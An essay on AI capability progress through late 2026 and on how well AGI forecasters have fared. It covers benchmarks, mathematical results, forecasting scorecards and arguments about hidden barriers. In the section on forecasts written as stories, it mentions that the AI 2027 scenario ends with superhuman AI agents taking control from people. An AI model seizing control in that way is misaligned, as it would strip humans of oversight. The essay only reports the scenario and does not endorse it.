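These scores may overstate how well models handle unfamiliar problems. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained newer models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as bare numbers, without mentioning ARC, the model's reasoning used the colours those numbers stand for in ARC. Keeping the test puzzles private stops a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on similar puzzles.

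ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no rules and no stated goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. If a model finishes a level in a actions, it earns

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

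where h is the number of actions used by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. Twice as many actions earn 25%, and ten times as many earn 1%. The best model at launch scored 0.37%. This wasn't just a harsh penalty for slow play. The foundation planned to stop models at five times the human count, where a finished level still earns 4%, so models scoring below 1% must have left most levels unfinished.

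An analysis in May showed where the models went wrong. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but not that it had to aim the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook a different game for the arcade classic Breakout, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

Scores then rose quickly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models scored between 70% and 79% by November, and that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in results released on 4 December. If a model finished every level equally efficiently, a score of 81.2% would mean it used about 11% more actions than the human baseline.

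All those figures come from the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's own setup also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. With that setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This is the only result in the table that took less than six months, but ARC Prize had released a preview in summer 2025, so developers had had over a year to work on this kind of game. ARC Prize also cautions that beating a set of small, closed games isn't proof of AGI, as ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports.

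### Mathematics

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of its problems. The top score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). On Tier 4, a harder set added in July 2025, the best score at launch was about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

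Those problems have known answers, so solving them doesn't require a discovery. In November 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum essay on scaling could still say that language models had produced no correct and novel idea in any academic field. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem for fluids under an outside force, proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time even when that force is smooth. Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

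On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers from 1859. The proof also covers a more general version on which large parts of number theory depend. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the work took about six weeks and that Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day.

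Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work is evidence on whether AI can invent as well as calculate. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof relied on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he substituted a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. So a person chose the approach and supplied at least one central idea, while the model supplied crucial steps that the person didn't yet fully understand. This refutes the claim that models produce nothing new, but it doesn't show whether a model would have chosen the same approach by itself. ARC Prize plans to test invention more directly with ARC-AGI-4, due in early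 2027.

### Long tasks

The reader who had worked in AI since 1979 named agency as the missing ability. That was a good diagnosis, and the obstacle took years to clear. By early 2023 the start-up Adept was already trying to train a neural network to use every software tool, but Karpathy says coding agents started to work in December 2025, almost three years later. By November 2026 the best agents could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week.

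Agency is the strongest case against the six-month claim, because companies badly wanted it and had plenty of money to spend on it. It also shows that a serious obstacle need not be permanent, since agents became useful without anyone discovering a separate theory of agency.

### What has not fallen

A 2023 essay that identified no lasting obstacle to AGI also complained that nobody knew how to make language models truthful. It treated this as a safety problem, but it is also an obstacle to AGI, because a system that often invents facts can't do most skilled jobs unsupervised.

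In October 2025, GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts on which a model can decline to answer. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that Claude models gave false answers far less often, though still more often than people. The difference suggests that known methods help a good deal, but the figures are over a year old.

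More recent evidence of unreliability comes from ordinary work. In November 2026 VentureBeat planted five faults in a real program of about 8,400 lines and gave each of four models three attempts at every fault. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 10 of its 15 attempts. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports that no model fixed the hardest case, in which two faults hid each other. The test was tiny, but a programmer who failed a third of the time on such faults would need close supervision. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted.

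The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to employment. It gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often reviewers find the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, so the best agent still fails on most projects. The best agent's odds of success improved 27-fold in those 13 months, from 1:39 to about 1:1.4. If the odds kept improving at that rate, the score would reach 80% around the middle of 2027. That projection is weak, because it rests on only two data points and about half of the latest score is one company's lead over its rivals.

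Robotics has improved from a low base. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics test Ember-0, up from a previous best of 20%. As for learning on the job, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called memory a key missing capability in August 2025, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic discussed it that month. More than a year later, none of the three companies has publicly demonstrated a model that improves over months of work as an employee does.

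### Ability without much economic effect

If AI has overcome so many obstacles, the effects ought to show up in the economy. In November 2026 the blogger Richard Hanania accepted that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but said this made it "even more puzzling" that AI had not brought growth, job losses or changes in daily life.

AI's effects on employment are hard to find. The Stanford policy institute SIEPR sees little evidence that AI has reduced employment or job postings in the most exposed occupations. Employment growth in coding-heavy occupations has slowed but remains positive. Some studies find a larger fall in postings for exposed jobs, but Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work that dates the start of the fall to 2022, before ChatGPT, and attributes it to rising interest rates. The economist Servaas Storm, a sharp critic of the AI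 industry, cites a survey of 6,000 firms in four countries in which about 80% of those using generative AI reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years.

The usual answer is that adoption lags behind ability. In material submitted to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) compares generative AI to the dynamo. Firms got the full benefit of electric power only after they reorganised production around it, and they may also have to redesign their work around AI.

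Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If it saved a quarter of the time on each of those tasks, total working time would fall by only about 1.4%, spread over several years. An effect that small is easy to miss in national statistics, however capable the models are.

But slow adoption can't be the whole explanation. A freelance client doesn't have to reorganise a company to accept a finished project, yet the best agent still fails on most projects in the Remote Labor Index. So some of the missing economic effect comes from agents' lack of ability. This matters more for a timeline than slow adoption does, because weak performance on ordinary projects means AGI is further away than the mathematics results suggest. It should soon be possible to tell the two explanations apart. If agents reach 80% on the index and employment in freelance-type work still doesn't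 change, adoption is the main constraint.

### What brought the obstacles down

Khoja and Hiscott sort advances into three grades. Ordinary research makes steady, incremental improvements. A standard breakthrough is about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, and a paradigm shift is as large as the pretrained transformer. They then ask which grade each remaining gap needs, using the ten-part definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, of which Khoja is a co-author. Each ability is worth ten points:

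| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points missing | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 | Not discussed |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 | Ordinary research |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 | Ordinary research |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 10 | Standard breakthrough |
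| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 | 6 | Ordinary research |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 6 | Ordinary research |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | 4 | Ordinary research |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 | Ordinary research |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** | |

Of the 30 points gained, 13 came in reasoning and mathematics, where the new reasoning method probably helped most. Another 10 came in vision and hearing, largely because developers let the model take in images and sound. On this account, only 10 of the 43 points still missing, those for storing memories, need a breakthrough. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

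The total may make the remaining distance look shorter than it is. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores because a severe weakness in one ability impairs the others. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, both models would get zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the equal weights are a choice and don't follow from the underlying theory of intelligence. They make each ability worth a tenth of the total, but an employee who can't remember yesterday has lost more than a tenth of their usefulness.

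The grades have held up fairly well so far. Khoja and Hiscott argued that models did badly on visual puzzles mostly because of poor perception rather than poor reasoning. On one visual IQ test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the problems as text. If perception was the main problem, ordinary research should have been enough to solve the ARC puzzles, and it was. Khoja and Hiscott were less able to explain models' trouble with physical intuition. On a test that asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance, and the forecast that ordinary research would fix this rested mainly on the general pace of progress.

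ARC-AGI-1 is the clearest case in which larger inputs were not enough. It remained unsolved from 2019 to 2024, even as developers made pretraining vastly larger, and models overcame it with a new method, reasoning before they answer. The foundation reports that even in March 2026 the newest models did poorly on it when they answered without reasoning first.

After 2024, developers mostly enlarged and refined what they had. They did more reinforcement learning, let models think for longer, ran more agents at once and wrote better software around them. The software could matter as much as the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on that benchmark rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed two settings. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, scored higher without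 changing any model's parameters. Their software has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan.

Their 99% is for public games, which is a real limitation. In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 4.6 used hand-built software and scored 97.1% on a game the software's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't. But within two months, GPT-6 Astra was doing something similar on unseen games without such software, turning each game into logical rules in its own shorthand. Marcus expected AI to need explicit rules and symbols, and LeCun expected it to need a model of how actions change the world. Here a language model built a simple version of both, in text, for small games.

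Pretraining alone therefore does not explain how the obstacles were overcome. Enlarging all four inputs explains most of the progress after 2024, including the progress in mathematics. But a forecaster in early 2023 could not have counted reinforcement learning on reasoning as an existing method, so the history of the whole period supports only the claim that scale and new research together overcame the obstacles.

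## How well the forecasters have done

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2031, but many of the people who give such dates have also made nearer-term forecasts, many of which can now be checked. In October 2026 Todd scored several groups of forecasters against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, though only slightly. When they promised something in six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have done well.

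| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task done with 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
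| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The first two forecasts predicted faster progress than most, but actual progress was much faster still. Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030.

Grading end-of-year forecasts in October somewhat exaggerates how often forecasters guessed too low, because a low forecast can be proved wrong as soon as events pass it, while a high one can't be proved wrong until its deadline. Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may yet turn out too high. But early grading can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath.

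Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Todd also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. This makes a large difference on FrontierMath, where the best score rose from about 2% in November 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025. Adding another 38 points for the following 13 months would have given a forecast of 78%. But the odds of success had improved 33-fold, from 1:49 to 1:1.5, and another 33-fold improvement gives about 96%. That is much closer to what happened, although it is easy to pick the right curve once the result is known.

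The ranking of groups is already changing. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Superforecasters gave a median of 3.5 hours, experts 3.4 and the public 3. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks that reliably in 2028, two years before the experts' date and nine years before the public's. They seem to have learned from their misses, but all three groups still underestimated progress in 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and it doubled sooner than most respondents can have expected.

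### The surprise in mathematics

AI researchers made the largest error. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked them when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

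Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading companies, who were the most likely to know what was coming, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less in such venues.

If a respondent thought the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054, then 30 years away, implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. Other informed people gave similar numbers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 6% a year. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, so this one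 doesn't prove that these people were badly calibrated, but it was far from their only underestimate of AI's progress in mathematics.

A few people expected progress too soon or were nearly right. In 2024 Aidan McLau, an AI engineer, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That would count as a miss, but it was only about nine months early, while the researchers' median forecast was 28 years late. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted world-class AI mathematicians within a year, which Marcus called "pure fantasy".

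The AI Impacts surveys also asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. None of these dates can be checked yet, but each was earlier than the last. Forecasters who make full use of their evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a run of revisions in one direction suggests they were reacting too slowly to new evidence. However, there were only three revisions, and different people answered each time.

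### Two larger scorecards

The best-designed test so far began in 2022, before ChatGPT. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists in various risks answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. Four of those were about how well AI would do on particular tests. This is how much probability each group gave to what actually happened:

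| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, competition-style problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on the MMLU exam | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters were pessimistic about AI specifically, not about technology in general, since they expected too much of green technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

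Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than either of two rules that need no expertise: assume that nothing changes, or assume that the current trend continues. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend line. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits both rules, but assuming no change would have done terribly on AI benchmarks.

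People who expected fast progress came closer in a survey about 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were much more bullish than the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed. Epoch AI compared their medians with the results:

| Measure | When forecasters answered | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
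|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
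| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, but the near-perfect one on FrontierMath makes the group look more accurate than it was. Two rows have a second starting score because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* explains that the median FrontierMath forecast made before o3 was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before the date it was meant for. People who answered later could see o3's score of 24% and forecast much higher scores.

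Some of the forecasters who underestimated Cybench scores hadn't extrapolated from past results and had relied on a sense that the test was hard. The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey's starting figure was several months out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling that, which was at the high end of the growth rates people were using, gives only $19 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

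The forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities and revenue, but they expected several times more public concern about it than there was. Most of the groups Todd scored were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. These results make it hard to say that forecasters are simply too cautious about AI.

### Forecasts written as stories

Some of the best-known forecasters write scenarios, which are harder to grade than numerical forecasts but cover more. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI progress. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

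Kokotajlo predicted that training costs would exceed $100 million in 2023 and that AI companies would earn them back that year. He expected the US to restrict chip sales to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022. He wrote that in 2025 people would no longer be excited by bigger models, but by running models for longer in "bureaucracies", where several copies call on one another and check one another's work. This fairly describes today's agents. He expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026 without yet affecting economic growth.

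His wrong predictions were just as specific. He thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse. He expected new chip factories too soon. He predicted that widespread AI propaganda would split the internet into separate systems for different political camps by 2026, which hasn't happened. He also thought companies would make agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, code and web research.

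Kokotajlo's predictions were best when he could ask what an engineer would naturally try next with existing technology, and worse when the answer depended on factories or politics. He says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years, and that some of his predictions were too vague to grade.

In April 2025 he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends with superhuman AI agents able to take control from people. It is easier to grade because it contains more numbers. The authors calculate that events have moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they include and how they combine them. At 80%, changes that take 12 months in the scenario have been taking about 15. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, and points out that it showed the authors' single most likely course of events, which was faster than their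 median forecast.

*AI 2027* underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It expected other changes too soon. The Chinese government hasn't merged the country's AI projects into one, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026, and polls show far less public concern about AI than the authors expected. They also now think AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they believed when they wrote the scenario. Its forecasts about coding and revenue have been the most accurate so far. Its most dramatic claims concern 2027 and later, so nobody can grade them yet.

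Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, makes forecasts that are easier to check. In January 2026 Cotra chose five kinds of activity and named two tasks for each, one that Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and one that Cotra gave it about a 20% chance of doing. If these estimates are well calibrated, AI should be able to do about four of the five easier tasks and about one of the five harder ones by the end of December.

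According to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks by mid-August: playing Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a simple text-based video game. It was close to making a short film, and it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Among the harder tasks, Cotra counts only a publishable mathematics paper as done, and only "in spirit", because AI may not be able to explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

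That makes three of five and one of five, with four and a half months to go, which is about what good calibration would produce. Cotra nevertheless concludes that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, because several came so early in the year. A separate forecast of the length of software task AI could do looked too low by March. Cotra also gives a reason to discount the result, which is that tasks that are easy to specify are both easy to make predictions about and the ones AI does best. Proving a hard theorem is easier to specify than planning a wedding, and AI likewise does better at mathematics than at freelance work.

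### Dates that passed

Confident forecasts of rapid change have a much worse record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than people within five years. Hospitals still train and employ them. Hinton was wrong partly because reading scans is only one part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also decide which scans to do, discuss the results with other doctors and take responsibility when something is unclear, so even a machine that read every scan perfectly wouldn't make them unnecessary.

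Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that "digital superintelligence", defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure". Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, and the best agent still fails on most ordinary freelance projects. When a forecaster postpones a date by a year and becomes more certain of it, we learn very little from the new date.

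AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists twelve prominent predictions. Of the five that had come due by August, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four that failed were Hinton's, Musk's for 2025, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code within six months, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* has a longer list and grades twelve predictions about 2025, nine of which overestimated AI progress. One of the few correct predictions was Marcus's, that no single AI system would manage more than four of a set of demanding tasks he had helped choose.

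This seems to contradict Todd, who found almost everyone's forecasts too slow. Much of the difference comes from how each list was made. A panel's organizers ask every member the same question and record every answer, including the unremarkable ones. Somebody who collects memorable predictions gets them mostly from people who expect something dramatic, as *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges. The panels also mostly forecast test scores and revenue, while the famous failures are mostly about AI replacing people or surpassing them at everything. Some of those failures were near misses. Altman's prediction about agents looks like one, since Karpathy says coding agents began to work in December 2025.

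People were giving wrong dates for AGI long before language models existed. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is close enough to matter but too far off for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. Experts' dates were much like everybody else's, as were failed predictions and those still open.

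The median forecast in the latest AI Impacts survey was 2042, which was 18 years away at the time and so falls within that range. But people who always say "in about 20 years" name a date one year later each year, while the AI Impacts median moved 19 years earlier in eight years. This suggests that researchers were responding to something besides habit, though it doesn't make 2042 right.

### From short forecasts to AGI

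The basic difficulty, as Sarma and colleagues point out in their RAND study, is that the field lacks resolved forecasts with which to calibrate forecasters. No forecast that gives a date for AGI has come true. Several have failed, but only those with early dates, such as 2025, can have failed by now. A prediction of 2060 cannot fail for decades, however foolish it is. A list of failed AGI dates would therefore contain only optimists, even if they were better forecasters than the sceptics.

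Many people published forecasts about AI in 2021, and readers now remember Kokotajlo's partly because so much of it came true. With enough authors, somebody would have looked prophetic by luck. *AI 2027* is better evidence about his judgement, because it became famous before anyone could know how accurate it would be.

Counting correct forecasts can also overstate a forecaster's record, because someone with ten correct benchmark forecasts may have been right about only one thing, that progress would be fast. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave each of the four AI test results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But all four happened largely because language models improved in general. If that single trend explains all four results,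 they amount to little more than one test, and the evidence favours the experts by only two or three to one. Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in the 2025 survey also rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability.

Accurate short-term forecasts don't settle when AGI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later. According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much closer a high score brings AGI, so both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive.

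The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's short-term results with participants' views on whether AI or other dangers would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and similarly found that the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. The comparison concerned risk rather than dates for AGI, and it included questions about climate and weapons as well as AI.

A more direct test is due in 2030. In the same tournament in 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The result will depend on what Bostrom counts as AGI.

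## How much weight a confident "no barrier" deserves

If a well-informed person sees no barrier between current AI and AGI, that is some evidence that there isn't one, because such people are more likely to see no barrier when none exists. The evidence is weaker the more often they would miss a real barrier.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of a real barrier, meaning a problem that will delay researchers for many years, and that AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by a certain date without such a barrier and a 10% chance with one. Before asking anyone else, the forecaster should give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by that date.

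An expert then reports seeing no barrier. Suppose experts report this 95% of the time when there is none, and 60% of the time when there is one, because they overlook it or think it will be easy. Bayes' rule gives the new chance that there is no barrier:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60} \approx 0.61$$

The forecast becomes 0.61 × 70% plus 0.39 × 10%, or about 47%, so the expert's confidence has moved it by only seven points. If experts missed a real barrier just 20% of the time, the same report would raise the forecast to about 60%. Here are the results for forecasters who start with different opinions about the barrier:

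| How often experts miss a real barrier | Forecast if a barrier seemed 20% likely | Forecast if it seemed 50% likely | Forecast if it seemed 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before any expert reports) | 58% | 40% | 22% |
| 60% of the time | 62% | 47% | 27% |
| 20% of the time | 67% | 60% | 43% |
| Never | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Even if an expert who never misses a barrier says there is none, the forecast can't rise above 70%, because other problems, such as a shortage of chips, could still delay AGI.

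Nobody has measured how often experts miss real barriers. The six-month claim of 2023 was wrong about most of the obstacles tested since, but someone who misjudges delays of two or three years can still be right that no obstacle will take fifteen years to overcome.

*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), by the researcher TsviBT (Tsvi), gives a reason to expect that experts will often miss a barrier. When a person talks fluently about an abstract branch of mathematics, we can infer that they would recognise its structures in a new setting. Tsvi argues that this inference fails for language models, because developers train them on tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by existing data. People rightly concluded from the models' fluency that they were surprisingly general, but in Tsvi's view they should also have concluded that fluency takes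 less general intelligence than they had thought. If a model can talk well even without the missing ideas, an expert who judges it by its talk will see no barrier even when one exists.

The evidence is better than it was in 2023. An agent that finishes a week's worth of programming has done much more than talk fluently, so an expert who sees no barrier today is probably less likely to be missing one.

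### What follows from seeing no obstacle

Tsvi also objects to inferring "it will soon work" from "nothing is in the way". For a bridge to hold weight, somebody has to know how to build it, and the absence of obstacles isn't enough.

Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that this is less true of things that grow. Animal breeders succeed without understanding much about how animals work inside. Tsvi answered that breeders choose among animals that evolution has already made to work, and that AI researchers have no comparable stock. This answer looks weaker than it did in 2023, because a pretrained model contains an enormous stock of patterns from human writing, and reinforcement learning strengthens the ones that work, a little like breeding. It is still unclear whether those patterns include everything that general intelligence needs.

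Another defence of the no-barrier view is that so many people are working on AGI that somebody will supply whatever is missing. Tsvi calls this an accounting mistake when people use it to argue that we already know enough. It may be a good reason to expect progress, but we can't use it to predict when AGI will arrive, because it leaves open how much is missing.

Forecasters also say that AGI needs only one more thing, such as memory or self-play. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered board games by playing against itself, and in principle self-play gives a program endless practice of increasing difficulty. But Tsvi thinks the self-play found in children and evolution is far richer than a program playing a copy of itself, so getting one version to work doesn't bring most of the benefits. Similarly, anyone who says that only continual learning is missing should say whether a model that rereads its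 own notes would count as learning continually.

### Several obstacles at once

Small doubts add up when several things must all go right. If AGI requires researchers to overcome five obstacles by a given date, and each independently has an 80% chance of being overcome in time, the chance of overcoming all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For AGI by that date to be more likely than not, each obstacle would need a chance of just over 87%.

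The obstacles are probably not independent, since more chips, more money and better AI research assistants would help with all of them. Suppose research is equally likely to go well or badly, and each obstacle has a 95% chance of being overcome if it goes well and a 65% chance if it goes badly. The average for each is still 80%, but the chance of overcoming all five rises to about 44%. If overcoming one always meant overcoming the rest, that chance would be 80%.

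The estimate also depends on how a forecaster lists the obstacles. A sceptic who splits "memory" into storing, retrieving and updating, and gives each an independent 80% chance, lowers the chance of solving memory from 80% to 51% without any new evidence. An optimist can point out that researchers usually have more than one way around a problem. Two independent approaches with a 55% chance each give an 80% chance that at least one works. And if AI needs to overcome only three of the five obstacles before it can take over the research on the other two, the 33% chance rises to 51%, though the AI would still need time to solve those two.

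### Demski and Tsvi

Tsvi and Abram Demski, both AI safety researchers, debated the question in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). They meant an AI more powerful than AGI in the usual sense, one that can do almost anything better than people or can keep improving itself without limit. Demski at first gave it a 50% to 60% chance of arriving by about 2030. Tsvi gave companies like OpenAI less than a 4% chance of producing it by then, and in a later comment put the probability nearer 0.5% or 1%.

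Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, and by 2024 Claude 3 Opus was roughly at graduate level in every subject. Tsvi replied that human level is a natural place to stop for a system that learns from human writing. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as stated.

Demski next argued that companies keep raising that limit. Training on text takes a model only as far as people can supply text. Training on people's ratings raises the limit to answers people can recognise as good, and training on checkable problems raises it to whatever a program can test, which may be far beyond human ability. Companies made both changes between November 2022 and September 2024, so Demski expected them to find another when they needed it. A model that could draw every conclusion implied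 by existing human knowledge would already be dangerous, even if it never produced an original idea.

Tsvi thinks that a strong mind needs a number of ideas about how to learn and think, and that evolution found them through a vast search but researchers mostly don't have them. The clearest sign that these ideas are missing is that models rarely form their own concepts. A child works out what a chair is largely alone and then learns the word, whereas a language model mostly takes the concept from people who already have it. A model also can't easily learn from text how people arrive at new ideas, because people rarely write that down. Mathematicians, for example, publish the finished proof and leave out the false starts.

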